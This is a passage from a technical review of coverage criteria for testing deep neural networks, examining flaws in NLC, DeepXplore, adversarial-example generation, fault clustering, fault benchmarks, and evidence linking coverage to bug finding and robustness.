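NLC's designers compared it with 12 earlier criteria, and only NLC met all eight of their requirements. That result is not very informative, since they wrote the requirements and designed NLC to meet them. The requirements don't include monotonicity, independence from order or an upper bound.

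NLC measures how widely a layer's outputs vary and how far they vary together. For neurons i and j with outputs oᵢ and oⱼ, the covariance is an average over the tests:

cov(i, j) = average of (oᵢ − mean of oᵢ) × (oⱼ − mean of oⱼ)

When i and j are the same neuron, this is the neuron's variance. For a layer of m neurons, the score adds up the sizes of all m² covariances, ignoring minus signs, and NLC adds up the layers:

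layer score = (1/m²) × (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j)

NLC = sum of the layer scores

On the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), the toy network's first hidden layer outputs (0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) after ReLU. The variances are 0.04, 1 and 0. The covariance of p₁ and p₂ is −0.2, and its absolute value is counted twice, for cov(1, 2) and cov(2, 1). The layer score is (0.04 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/9 = 0.16. The second hidden layer outputs (0.8, 1.2, 0) and (0, 12, 8), and the same calculation gives 96.04/9, or about 10.67. Adding the two layer scores gives an NLC of 10.83. NLC is not a share of a total, unlike the 83% and 22% that these tests scored under neuron and sign-sign coverage.

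NLC's scale also changes from network to network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the test images raised NLC above its training-data level by 1.03 for ResNet50 and by 404 for VGG16. On ImageNet, the increases were 6,006 and 20,328.

### Falling scores and the order of tests

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, is a full-length critique of NLC. Two of its five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, invented surprise adequacy, which had performed poorly in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Most of the critique relies on arithmetic that anyone can check.

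Suppose two tests give a neuron the activations +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 keeps the mean at 0 but lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite scores 37.5% lower even though it includes every test in the smaller one.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, and their program counts a new test only if it raises the score. This keeps the score from falling but makes it depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the program ignores +5 and −5, and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises from 0 to 25, and +10 and −10 then raise it to 62.5. A third order, +10, +5, −10, −5, gives 72.2, because the program ignores only the last test.

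To see how much input order matters in practice, the critics computed NLC for three image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, shuffling each set 20 times. Without shuffling, the score was the same on every run. With shuffling, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet.

A 10% difference is small next to some of the gaps that Yuan and colleagues reported. On ResNet50, the CIFAR-10 test set scored more than twice as high as a much less varied set of images. But for an image-generating network trained on ImageNet, a suite half the size of the full one scored only 8% lower (3,307 against 3,597). Nobody has measured the order effect for that network, but if it is as large as the one for the ImageNet classifiers, it could reverse the ranking of the two suites.

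*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) notes similar weaknesses in language models. NLC may fall when the added samples are very close to existing ones, and a variant called NLC+ is sensitive to the order of the inputs. But NLC gave sensible results on all three models in the paper's experiments. On one of them, doubling the samples from the same categories raised NLC only from 0.107 to 0.109, while an equally large suite that included new categories scored 0.188.

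The critics seem too generous when they say that no other criterion they examined fails as NLC does. Cluster-based coverage, which Yuan and colleagues included in their comparison, counts a new cluster whenever an input's activations lie further than some threshold from the existing clusters. This count can depend on the order of the tests. With a threshold of 10 and clusters that stay where their first test put them, tests at 0, 6 and 12, run in that order, form two clusters, at 0 and 12. If the test at 6 comes first, the other two are both within 10 of it, so there is only one cluster.

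A well-behaved score is possible even with continuous outputs. One repair would be to report the highest value that any subset of the suite achieves. This score can't fall as tests are added and doesn't depend on their order, but a suite of just 20 tests has about a million subsets to check. The critics suggest that measures based on volume might work, though they would take more computation and be harder to interpret as percentages.

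### Lost correlations and dominant layers

Adding up the sizes of the covariances also discards much of what NLC is supposed to capture. The critics give two covariance matrices for a layer of three neurons, each with variances of 4. In one, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, the first and third neurons have a covariance of 2, and the second varies independently. Both matrices add up to 16, so the layer gets the same score in both cases.

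An even simpler case undermines one argument for NLC. Yuan and colleagues object that older criteria would give the same score if a cloud of two neurons' outputs were rotated by 90 degrees. Suppose one suite gives two neurons the outputs (0, 0) and (10, 10), so that they rise together, and another gives (0, 10) and (10, 0), so that one rises as the other falls. The second set of outputs is the first rotated by 90 degrees. The covariance changes from 25 to −25, but NLC ignores the sign, so the layer score is 25 for both. If a tester combines the suites, the covariance becomes zero and the score drops to 12.5, even though the combined suite shows both kinds of behaviour.

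The critics propose replacing it with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume of the cloud of outputs. The determinant is 56 for their first matrix and 48 for the second, so it does distinguish them. They mention the computation it requires and admit that it wouldn't solve the deeper problems. Another drawback is that the determinant is zero whenever a neuron's output never varies, as with p₃ in the toy example, or the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons.

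Summing over layers is also a problem, because layers with large outputs dominate the total. In the toy network, the second hidden layer supplies over 98% of the total. In the critics' measurements, the last layer supplied more than 89% in every case. The critics recommend reporting each layer separately, much as code coverage tools report each file. The drawback is that one suite may score higher than another on one layer and lower on a different layer, so the two can't be ranked overall.

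### Diversity and failures are not coverage

Yuan and colleagues had no independent measure of test quality to compare NLC with, so they built suites whose ranking they thought obvious. One was the ordinary test set, and the other two were made of randomly noised copies of 100 test images, one as large as the test set and the other ten times as large. They assumed that a good criterion would rank the real test set first, the larger noisy set second and the smaller one third. NLC ranked them in this order for all the image classifiers, while most older criteria gave the highest score to the largest suite.

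The critics object that coverage and diversity are different things. A suite of only very different, unusual cases can leave most ordinary inputs untested. They also doubt that the noisy suites produce less diverse activations in the network. In their experiment, noisy suites built from 100 random images produced nearly the same average distribution of activations as the full CIFAR-10 test set. The difference was about 200 times larger when all 100 images came from a single cluster of similar images. This result weakens the assumed ranking but doesn't refute it, because an average over neurons can hide differences in which neurons are active together.

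The same dispute arises over whether failing tests should raise a coverage score. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a suite of adversarial examples, nearly all of which the network gets wrong, should score higher than the ordinary test set. NLC did score them higher for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, rising by 1.0 on the test set and by 2.4 and 22.9 on two kinds of adversarial examples. But in ordinary software, a single test can crash a program while covering very little code, and a broad suite can cover nearly all the code without a failure. A criterion that ranks the test set higher is therefore not necessarily wrong.

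Yuan and colleagues also altered 1,000 test images as an attack would, but kept only alterations that left the network's answers unchanged. They expected this suite to score above zero and below the full test set of 10,000 images, and only NLC met that expectation in every case. The critics reply that such images lie closer to the border between classes and may therefore be better tests. They made 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network; the ordinary test set killed 44 and the altered images killed 46. This is weak evidence against the original ranking, because the margin is only two mutants and the critics seem to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues relied partly on the ordinary suite being ten times larger. The critics' general objection doesn't depend on this result.

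To avoid such disputes, the critics recommend comparing criteria on a series of growing test suites, each containing the one before. This works only if the criteria are monotone.

### NLC as a guide for generating tests

The critics accept one of the experiments as straightforward and properly designed. In it, a program repeatedly altered images with changes such as rotation, blurring and different brightness. It kept an altered image only if the change stayed within a size limit and raised the chosen criterion's score. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images kept under NLC and 1,063 of the 1,817 kept under neuron coverage. It misclassified 4,730 of 10,000 images altered at random. The random run had no limit on the size of the change, which should, if anything, have made failures easier to produce.

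The critics agree that NLC can be useful for guiding test generation, although its lack of monotonicity is a drawback. Generation only requires checking whether the latest image adds something, so it doesn't need a percentage or a maximum. NLC is therefore best described as a test criterion, because it can guide a search but can't measure what share of the testing is complete.

Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but in their original paper they defend their measure's lack of a maximum. They argue that a score of 100% can mislead, because nobody can yet eliminate wrong predictions. With a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone bring ResNet to 100% neuron coverage, after which the score can no longer guide a test generator. This is a fair complaint about an easy criterion, but a longer list of requirements, such as covering many sections of each neuron's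 range, would postpone the problem and keep the maximum.

### What published guidance asks for

Standards bodies have treated structural coverage of neural networks cautiously. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), a technical report on testing systems that contain AI, has a chapter on white-box testing of neural networks, which uses their internal structure. It covers neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage, and has a section on how effective these measures are. But a technical report of this kind describes the state of the art, so it doesn't require anyone to use them.

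ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, a technical specification published in November 2025, requires testers to identify the risks of a system and choose test approaches that address them. These approaches can include a technique and a matching coverage measure. For unit testing, the specification suggests structure-based techniques for the code "beneath the level of the AI model", not for the model as a whole. Testing the trained model is a separate level, aimed at risks such as incorrect results and bias. The specification also has a clause on specialist coverage measures, so the passage on unit testing doesn't rule out coverage of the network itself.

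MC/DC is required for the most critical aviation software. For machine learning, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the *Concept Paper*, requires developers to define and verify the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Coverage of that domain would count operating conditions, such as combinations of altitude and speed, instead of neurons.

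## What counts as a bug, and how is bug finding measured?

Coverage records what the tests have exercised. A tester who wants to find bugs has to count something else, and studies have counted five different things:

| What a study counts | What decides that something is wrong | Failures or faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements between similar networks | The other networks' answers | Failures |
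| Adversarial examples | The label of a nearly identical input | Failures |
| Mispredictions on natural inputs | A person's label | Failures |
| Clusters of mispredictions | A person's label, then a clustering program | Estimated faults |
| Mistakes in training code or settings | A developer's fix | Faults |

### Disagreements between similar networks

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to find failures without manually labeled inputs. It gives the same input to several networks trained for the same task and compares their outputs. If one steering network turns right while two others turn left, at least one of the three is probably wrong.

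DeepXplore looks for such inputs by gradient ascent, which raises a score in many small steps. For an image x that all the networks put in class c, the score is:

score(x) = (the other networks' confidence in c, added up) − λ₁ × (network j's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (activation of neuron n)

The first two terms push network j away from the others. The third pushes a new neuron above its threshold. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance these aims, and the search goes as follows:

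1. Take an unlabelled image, called a seed, that all the networks put in the same class, and pick network j at random.
2. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated yet.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel gets brighter.
4. Adjust the gradient to keep the image realistic. To imitate a change of lighting, for instance, every pixel has to change by the same amount.
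5. Add a multiple of the gradient to the image.
6. Run all the networks on the result. If they disagree, save the image and go on to the next seed. If not, return to step 2.

Suppose three networks each classify a seed as a car with 90% confidence. With λ₁ = 1, the first two terms come to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. Some steps later, the confidences for "car" are 0.85, 0.8 and 0.4, and the two terms come to 1.25. If the only other class is "face", the third network now classifies the input as "face" and the search has succeeded.

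Pei and colleagues tried this in 2017 on 15 networks trained on handwritten digits, photographs, driving video, PDF files or Android apps. Starting from 2,000 seeds, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. In one, a driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The generated tests also activated 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random inputs.

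The number of disagreements is a poor measure of how good a network is. LeNet-4 was slightly more accurate than LeNet-1 on the digits (98.59% against 98.33%), yet DeepXplore found 1,968 disagreements for LeNet-4 and 1,073 for LeNet-1. The count also depends on how much the networks differ. When two copies of LeNet-1 were trained on sets that differed by a single image, the search found no disagreements in 1,000 steps. This oracle also misses any mistake that all the networks make.

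Pei and colleagues themselves warn against using the raw count of failures, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same root cause. In each of three runs on digits, adding the neuron term lowered the number of disagreements, in one case from 871 to 776. (*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) cites a similar result by Harel-Canada and colleagues.) Pei and colleagues argue that the remaining failures were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance between each generated image and its own seed. A larger distance shows that the search changed the images more, but not that the images differed more from one another or failed for different reasons.

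One DeepXplore experiment did trace failures to a known fault. It used two networks, one trained on correctly labelled digits and the other on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". DeepXplore generated images that the first network classified as nines and the second as ones, and a search for the most similar training images found 95.6% of the mislabelled images. This method requires a network trained on clean data for comparison, which a tester who suspects bad data will rarely have.

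### Adversarial examples

Sun and colleagues count adversarial examples, so their oracle is the label that a person gave the original image.

To generate tests for a pair of neurons, their program takes an existing image and looks for a second one that covers the pair together with it. The digit networks are small enough for an exact method. Once the program fixes which neurons are active, the network's formula is linear, and a standard solver can find the image that meets the condition with the smallest possible change to any pixel. On ten digit networks, each at least 97% accurate, the results were:

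| Criterion | Coverage | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

They also tested VGG16, a large network for photographs, on 2,000 random pairs of features under the sign-sign rule. The adversarial share was 10.5% when a feature could contain up to 0.1% of a layer's neurons, 13.6% at 0.5%, and 14.6% at 1%.

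Sun and colleagues take these shares as support for their criteria, but the generator was designed to look for the smallest change. Its tests therefore tend to stay close to correctly labelled images, where any change of label counts as an adversarial example. Another generator could cover the same pairs with larger changes and get a different share. On VGG16 the solver would have been too slow, so the program used a gradient search that starts from the fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack for making adversarial examples. Some of the 10.5% to 14.6% may be due to the attack alone.

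To test whether the criterion helps find bugs, one could alter the same number of images by similar amounts, without regard to any pair of neurons, and count the adversarial examples. If their share were also about 10%, the criterion would have contributed nothing to bug finding. Sun and colleagues report no such comparison. They compare sign-sign coverage with a version that reduces computation by keeping only the ten largest weights into each neuron. The two find similar shares of adversarial examples, but both test suites follow the criterion, so the comparison doesn't show whether the criterion helps.

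A search without the criterion might do well. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) argues that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions into which structural criteria divide the input space. If so, a search that makes small changes could find them almost anywhere. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) did keep the number of tests fixed, using 200 suites of 1,000 images each. Suites with more adversarial examples tended to have lower sign-sign coverage (correlation −0.54). Those examples came from a separate attack, so this result doesn't establish how well Sun and colleagues' generator works.

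### Generated inputs that are no longer fair tests

Both methods assume that altering an input doesn't change its correct answer. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people whether this holds. They ran five test generators on classifiers for MNIST digits, SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and ImageNet. Every seed image showed a five for the digit tasks and a pizza for ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet.

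The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two of them looked at each image and either named the class it showed or said that it showed nothing of the right kind. An image counted as valid if both named a class, and the researchers discarded it if only one did. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that still showed the same class as the seed.

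| Generator | What it alters | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | The code from which a generative network draws the image | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative network | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | A line drawing of the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not run |

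On the house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. Sinvad did worst relative to how good its images looked. People recognised 90% of them as house numbers, but only 9% of those were still fives, so about 8 in 100 reported failures were real. In the other cases, the network's changed answer may well have been correct.

DLFuzz makes very slight changes, so its 50% on house numbers is surprising. Many of the house-number images are small and blurred, and some may have been hard to read before they were changed. The two assessors agreed on the validity of only 68% to 76% of these images, depending on the generator. The ImageNet figures come from very few images, and for Sinvad the assessors agreed on only ten.

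Automatic filters don't reliably identify valid test inputs. Riccio and Tonella tried two that reject images unlike the training data, and these agreed with people about validity 78% of the time. The filters accepted 35% of DeepXplore's digit images, while people accepted 81%. The filters apparently rejected so many because the grey backgrounds were unlike the training data. Neither filter checks whether the digit itself has changed, for example from a five to a six.

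### Mispredictions and the faults behind them

Natural inputs avoid this difficulty because a person has labelled each one as it stands. The usual count is the number of test images the network gets wrong, which depends heavily on how well the network was trained. The LeNet-5 that Pei and colleagues used got about 104 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong, while the LeNet-5 in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) got 1,215 wrong.

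Many of those 1,215 failures may share a cause, as with the snowy cats. Suppose 100 of them are sevens with a crossbar, which the training data lack. The network would fail every test in a suite of those 100 images, but the suite would reveal only one gap in the data.

The 2021 paper estimates the number of faults by grouping similar failures:

1. Collect every image that the network gets wrong, in the training set as well as the test set.
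2. Describe each image by 512 numbers, which a separate network trained on photographs (VGG-16) computes, and add the right class and the predicted class.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer, keeping similar images close together.
4. Run a clustering program that treats each dense group of images as one cluster and leaves isolated images out.
5. Count each cluster as one fault.

The number of failures turns out to be a poor guide to the number of clusters:

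| Network and data | Failures on test images | Test images left out | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
| LeNet-5 on SVHN | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

LeNet-5 failed on more than twice as many house numbers as ResNet20 did on small photographs, but its failures formed fewer clusters.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, turned these clusters into a score for test suites. If a suite S reveals F_S faults, and the whole data set reveals F, then:

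fault detection rate = F_S / min(size of S, F)

The denominator is the number of tests or the number of known faults, whichever is smaller, because each test is assumed to expose at most one fault. Ten tests that reveal all four known faults score 4/4, or 100%. Three tests, two of which fail because of the same fault, score 1/3, or 33%. The suite of 100 barred sevens would score 1/85, or about 1%, for LeNet-5 on MNIST, which has 85 clusters.

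DeepGD is also a method for choosing which images to label. It looks for suites that combine uncertainty and diversity. An image's uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. An image scores 0.5 if the network splits its confidence evenly between two classes, and 0.18 if the split is 90% to 10%. Diversity is calculated from the VGG-16 descriptions of the images. The program starts with 700 random suites and recombines the better ones over 300 rounds.

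With 100 tests, DeepGD detected between 39% and 59% of the possible faults on six combinations of network and dataset. Random suites detected 10% to 14%, and suites chosen for neuron coverage detected 4% to 25%. On LeNet-5 for MNIST, DeepGD detected 40% of the faults, or 34 clusters, while random suites detected 13%, or 11 clusters.

DeepGD's lead over the next-best method averaged only two percentage points, and the scoring may favour it, because the clusters are defined by the same VGG-16 descriptions that DeepGD uses to diversify its choices. This overlap can't explain DeepGD's large lead over random choice, since methods that use only uncertainty also beat random choice easily. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also retrained the networks, which gives a check that doesn't involve clusters. They added 300 chosen images to the training data and tested the networks on rotated, blurred and otherwise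 altered images. LeNet-5's accuracy on digits rose by 15.8 points with DeepGD's choices and by at most 13.1 with any other method's. On clothing images, the gains were nearly equal, at 7.7 points with DeepGD and 7.6 with the next-best method.

It is harder to establish that a cluster is a fault. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) retrained networks on most of the failures in one cluster. Accuracy was significantly higher on that cluster and lower on the others, and the paper concludes that different clusters are distinct faults. But retraining tends to help with inputs that resemble the new training data, regardless of why the network failed on them, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the clusters differ than that each has a single cause.

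The result also depends on the clustering tools. For a set of Android apps, the same paper measured how well separated the clusters were on a scale from −1 to 1, and changing only the compression step lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.06. Fault counts are therefore comparable only if the same procedure produced them. Researchers still use the approach because they lack a better one, as *CAFD* (2026) does.

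For language models, similar-looking failures are an even less reliable sign of a common cause. *ProbeAgent* (2026) studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, and notes that similar unsuccessful outcomes can have different causes. It therefore uses a language model to judge whether two failures in a sample share a mechanism, based on what explains them, what triggers them and what would correct them. Linking these pairs can put quite different failures in the same group, so the method also checks the overall similarity of each group. The count of faults therefore depends on how well one language model explains and compares the mistakes of another.

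Another approach starts with faults that researchers introduce themselves. *TopoMap* (2025) divides inputs into clusters and compares sound networks with mutants trained with a deliberate mistake. The paper argues that a mistake affecting all of training may do most of its damage on inputs that were already difficult. In that case, a cluster marks a weak spot in the network, and one mistake may cause several weak spots.

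### Mistakes in training code and settings

Training mistakes are the closest equivalent to bugs in ordinary software. A programmer may choose the wrong activation function, leave out a layer or prepare the data badly. A developer's fix serves as the oracle. If the corrected version works and the original doesn't, the original had a fault. Researchers collect pairs of faulty and corrected programs into benchmarks, mostly from Stack Overflow and GitHub, and use them to evaluate tools that find or repair faults.

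Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked how real these faults are. They examined 490 faults from five benchmarks and excluded 185, for reasons such as dead links, duplicates and questions that described no fault at all. They then checked the other 305 against four conditions:

| Condition | Share of the 305 faults that meet it |
|---|---|
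| The faulty code matches the original source. | 52.8% |
| The fix matches the one in the source. | 72.8% |
| The training data match the source. | 71.8% |
| The training data are realistic. | 42.6% |
| All four | 15.4% (47 faults) |

One of the mismatches began with a digit classifier that was only 10% accurate. Someone on Stack Overflow spotted that the programmer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, and correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The "fixed" program in the benchmark also changes two activation functions and the batch size, which nobody had suggested. Another entry comes from a question about predicting toxicity. The benchmark trains the network on the question's list of target values, cut into eight columns, instead of the original data.

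The criteria behind the 15.4% figure are too strict for one large group of faults. Of the 305 faults, 142 come from a benchmark of tensor-shape faults, in which a layer receives an array of numbers with the wrong dimensions. These faults crash the program whether or not the data are realistic. When Jahangirova and colleagues waived the two data conditions for this benchmark, 90 of the 305 faults (30%) qualified.

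They then tried to reproduce those 90, running each faulty and each fixed program 20 times. For faults that lowered performance, the worst run of the fixed program had to be at least as good as the best run of the faulty one, and the improvement had to be statistically significant. They reproduced 49 faults, or 54%. Without the tensor-shape benchmark, the figure is 20 out of 46, or 43%. Outdated software accounted for 19 of the 41 unsuccessful attempts. In nine others, the fix made no significant difference.

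Mutants are an alternative, but they imitate only some of these mistakes. DeepCrime, the tool that produced the mutants for *TopoMap*, could recreate 20% of the 305 faults. If we exclude the two benchmarks it suits least, one of which contains the tensor-shape faults, it could recreate 43% of the remaining faults.

Even a perfect benchmark of training mistakes would measure something different from a count of mispredictions. A tensor-shape fault usually stops the program before there is a trained network to test, so test images can't reveal it. A network can also get some images wrong, and will, even if its developers made no identifiable mistake.

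## Does higher coverage find more bugs or show a more robust network?

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups ran tests, mostly on image classifiers, and found little evidence that higher coverage means a test suite finds more bugs or that the tested network is more robust. Either link would make high coverage worth the effort, and early papers on coverage criteria largely assumed one or the other.

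### Coverage and robustness scores

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks, 14 on MNIST digits and 11 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately with each set of adversarial examples added to the training data, which produced 75 more networks. They then measured the coverage that the standard test images achieved on each of the 100 networks and compared it with two measures of robustness.

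The Lipschitz constant limits how far a network's outputs can move when its inputs change. For a fully connected layer, it is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights into any one neuron. The network's constant is the product of its layers' constants. The toy network from the earlier sections has layer constants of 5, 14 and 2, so its constant is 140. If neither input changes by more than 0.01, no output can change by more than 1.4. A lower constant is better, but the true limit may be much lower than this constant, because the calculation assumes the worst case in every layer at once.

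The CLEVER score estimates how much an image must change before any adversarial example becomes possible, so a higher score is better.

Dong and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how often two measures rank a pair of networks in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree and −1 if they never do. Neuron coverage had correlations of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER robustness score, so the network with higher coverage had the lower score in roughly 58% to 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive result was a weak correlation on CIFAR-10 between the CLEVER score and strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons pushed above their training maximum.

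All the networks for a dataset received the same test images, so any difference in coverage came from the networks and isn't evidence that thorough testing makes a network fragile. A network whose neurons respond to almost everything will get high coverage without any extra testing. The experiment shows that coverage on a fixed suite is a poor way to pick the more robust of two networks, but it can't show whether a suite with higher coverage would find more bugs.

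A second comparison is closer to what testers do. For each retrained network, Dong and colleagues compared how much the adversarial examples had raised coverage with how much retraining had raised robustness. The only significant correlation was a negative one, between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. They suggest that retraining is too unlike an ordinary bug fix. A programmer can correct a faulty line and leave the rest alone, whereas retraining may produce a rather different network.

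One weakness of this comparison is that the sets of adversarial examples differed in size. They included only successful attacks, and on one family of digit networks, one attack succeeded 25% of the time and the other two 81%. More examples would tend to raise coverage regardless of their quality.

### When a larger suite explains both

Suppose a network gets 10% of images wrong, at random, and a coverage criterion has 100 items. Each image covers one item, also at random, so covering a new item has nothing to do with causing a failure. On average, three suites of different sizes would give these results:

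| Images in the suite | Coverage | Failures | Share of images that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 | 10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 5 | 10% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 20 | 10% |

Coverage and failures rise together only because the suite grows. Across many suites of 50 images, coverage would vary a little by chance, but the expected number of failures would always be 5.

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier experiments did not separate the effect of adversarial examples from the effect of a larger test set. Ma and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, had doubled a test set by adding adversarial examples and taken the rise in coverage as support for their criteria. Chen and colleagues compared this with adding ordinary images. On a CIFAR-10 network, 5,000 test images gave a multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding another 5,000 ordinary images raised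 it to 64.5%, while adding 5,000 adversarial examples instead raised it only to 63.8%.

Chen and colleagues therefore kept the size of the suites fixed in their main experiment. They used nine networks that classified digits, photographs or spoken words, or steered a car. For each network and each type of attack, they built 500 suites with a random mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs, and checked whether suites with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, and called anything below 0.4 weak.

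With 1,000 inputs per suite, neuron coverage never had a correlation above 0.34 in the 29 combinations of network and attack. It fell to −0.86 for a steering network when the attack altered the lighting. Multisection coverage reached 0.4 in one combination and had a significant negative correlation in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best of the five structural criteria, but it reached 0.4 in only five combinations. (The negative result for sign-sign coverage in the previous section comes from a smaller experiment in the same study.)

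The correlation depended heavily on the type of attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, but at most 0.14 for the other three attacks. The fast gradient sign method doesn't try to keep the change to the image small, as the other three do, so its images are more likely to push neurons out of their training range, which is what this criterion counts. An evaluation using only this attack would have made the criterion look much better than it was.

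Surprise coverage, which measures how far inputs differ from the training data, gave more promising results. The density-based version had moderate or strong correlations for five of the nine networks, with values of 0.91 to 0.92 on digits. On the two ImageNet networks, the correlations never exceeded 0.19. The results also depended heavily on the upper limit for surprise, which the tester chooses. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations on digits fell to between −0.23 and 0.08.

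They also built test suites from only ordinary images and recordings, and compared coverage with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. Of 61 combinations of network and criterion, 45 showed no significant correlation, and no correlation reached 0.4. Surprise coverage on digits had done very well with adversarial examples, but here its correlation was only 0.12.

These last results are weaker evidence than they seem, because random suites of ordinary inputs all contain similar numbers of failures. One of the CIFAR-10 networks was 91.45% accurate, so about 95% of random suites of 1,000 images would contain between 68 and 103 failures. With so little variation, even a fairly good measure might show only a weak correlation.

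### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Comparing ready-made suites doesn't reveal what happens when a tester sets out to increase coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, did this by giving two standard attacks a second goal, which was to spread activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer:

quantity to minimise = (the attack's own terms) + λ × (unevenness of the activations)

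Unevenness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of activity in a layer is from an even one. For a layer of four neurons, it is zero if they share the activity equally and ln 4, or about 1.39, if one neuron has all of it. The tester sets λ, and a higher value puts more weight on evenness. With an activation threshold of 0.2, the extra term raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% of its original value.

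The experiment used eight networks for digits, photographs or steering, and produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each, so suite size could not explain the results. Attacks succeeded less often as they gave more weight to evenness. The average success rate fell from 65% with λ at zero to 53% at 1 and 35% at 100,000.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and attack success for each network, attack and threshold. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were both strong and positive, while 33 were negative. They took this as a sign that increasing neuron coverage is likely to harm bug finding, but their figures suggest almost no relationship. When they averaged the correlations for each of the two attacks at each of four thresholds, seven of the eight averages were between −0.08 and 0.10. The fall in the success rate is better evidence of harm, but adding any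 second goal to the attack, even one unrelated to coverage, might have had the same effect.

They also used two automatic scores to check whether the images still looked natural. One measures how recognisable and varied a set of images is, and the other measures how closely the set resembles the originals. Only 1 of 64 results linked higher coverage strongly to more natural images, and 44 linked it to less natural ones. This matters for bug finding because a network's wrong answer on an unrecognisable image may not be a real failure, as the human assessments in the previous section showed.

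The last check was whether the network's answers stayed varied. A suite that makes a network answer "dog" every time tests little of its behaviour, even if every answer is wrong. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured this by Pielou's evenness, which ecologists use to describe how evenly a population is divided among species:

evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

Here k is the number of classes and p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the network's answers that each class gets. With ten classes, evenness is 1 if each class gets a tenth of the answers, and 0.30 if two classes get half each. Higher neuron coverage was strongly associated with more even answers in 3 of 64 results and with less even answers in 21. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage pushes images towards those classes.

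### Retraining on inputs that add coverage

A test suite might also be useful after testing, as retraining data. Yan, Tao and colleagues examined this in 2020 and found that networks didn't improve steadily as the coverage of their training data rose. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) with an additional dataset of satellite images and a larger network, and got the same result.

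They also added a more direct test of whether coverage matters. It used DeepHunter, a program that makes random changes to images, such as rotating, blurring or brightening them:

1. Split the training images into several parts.
2. Let DeepHunter change the images in one part.
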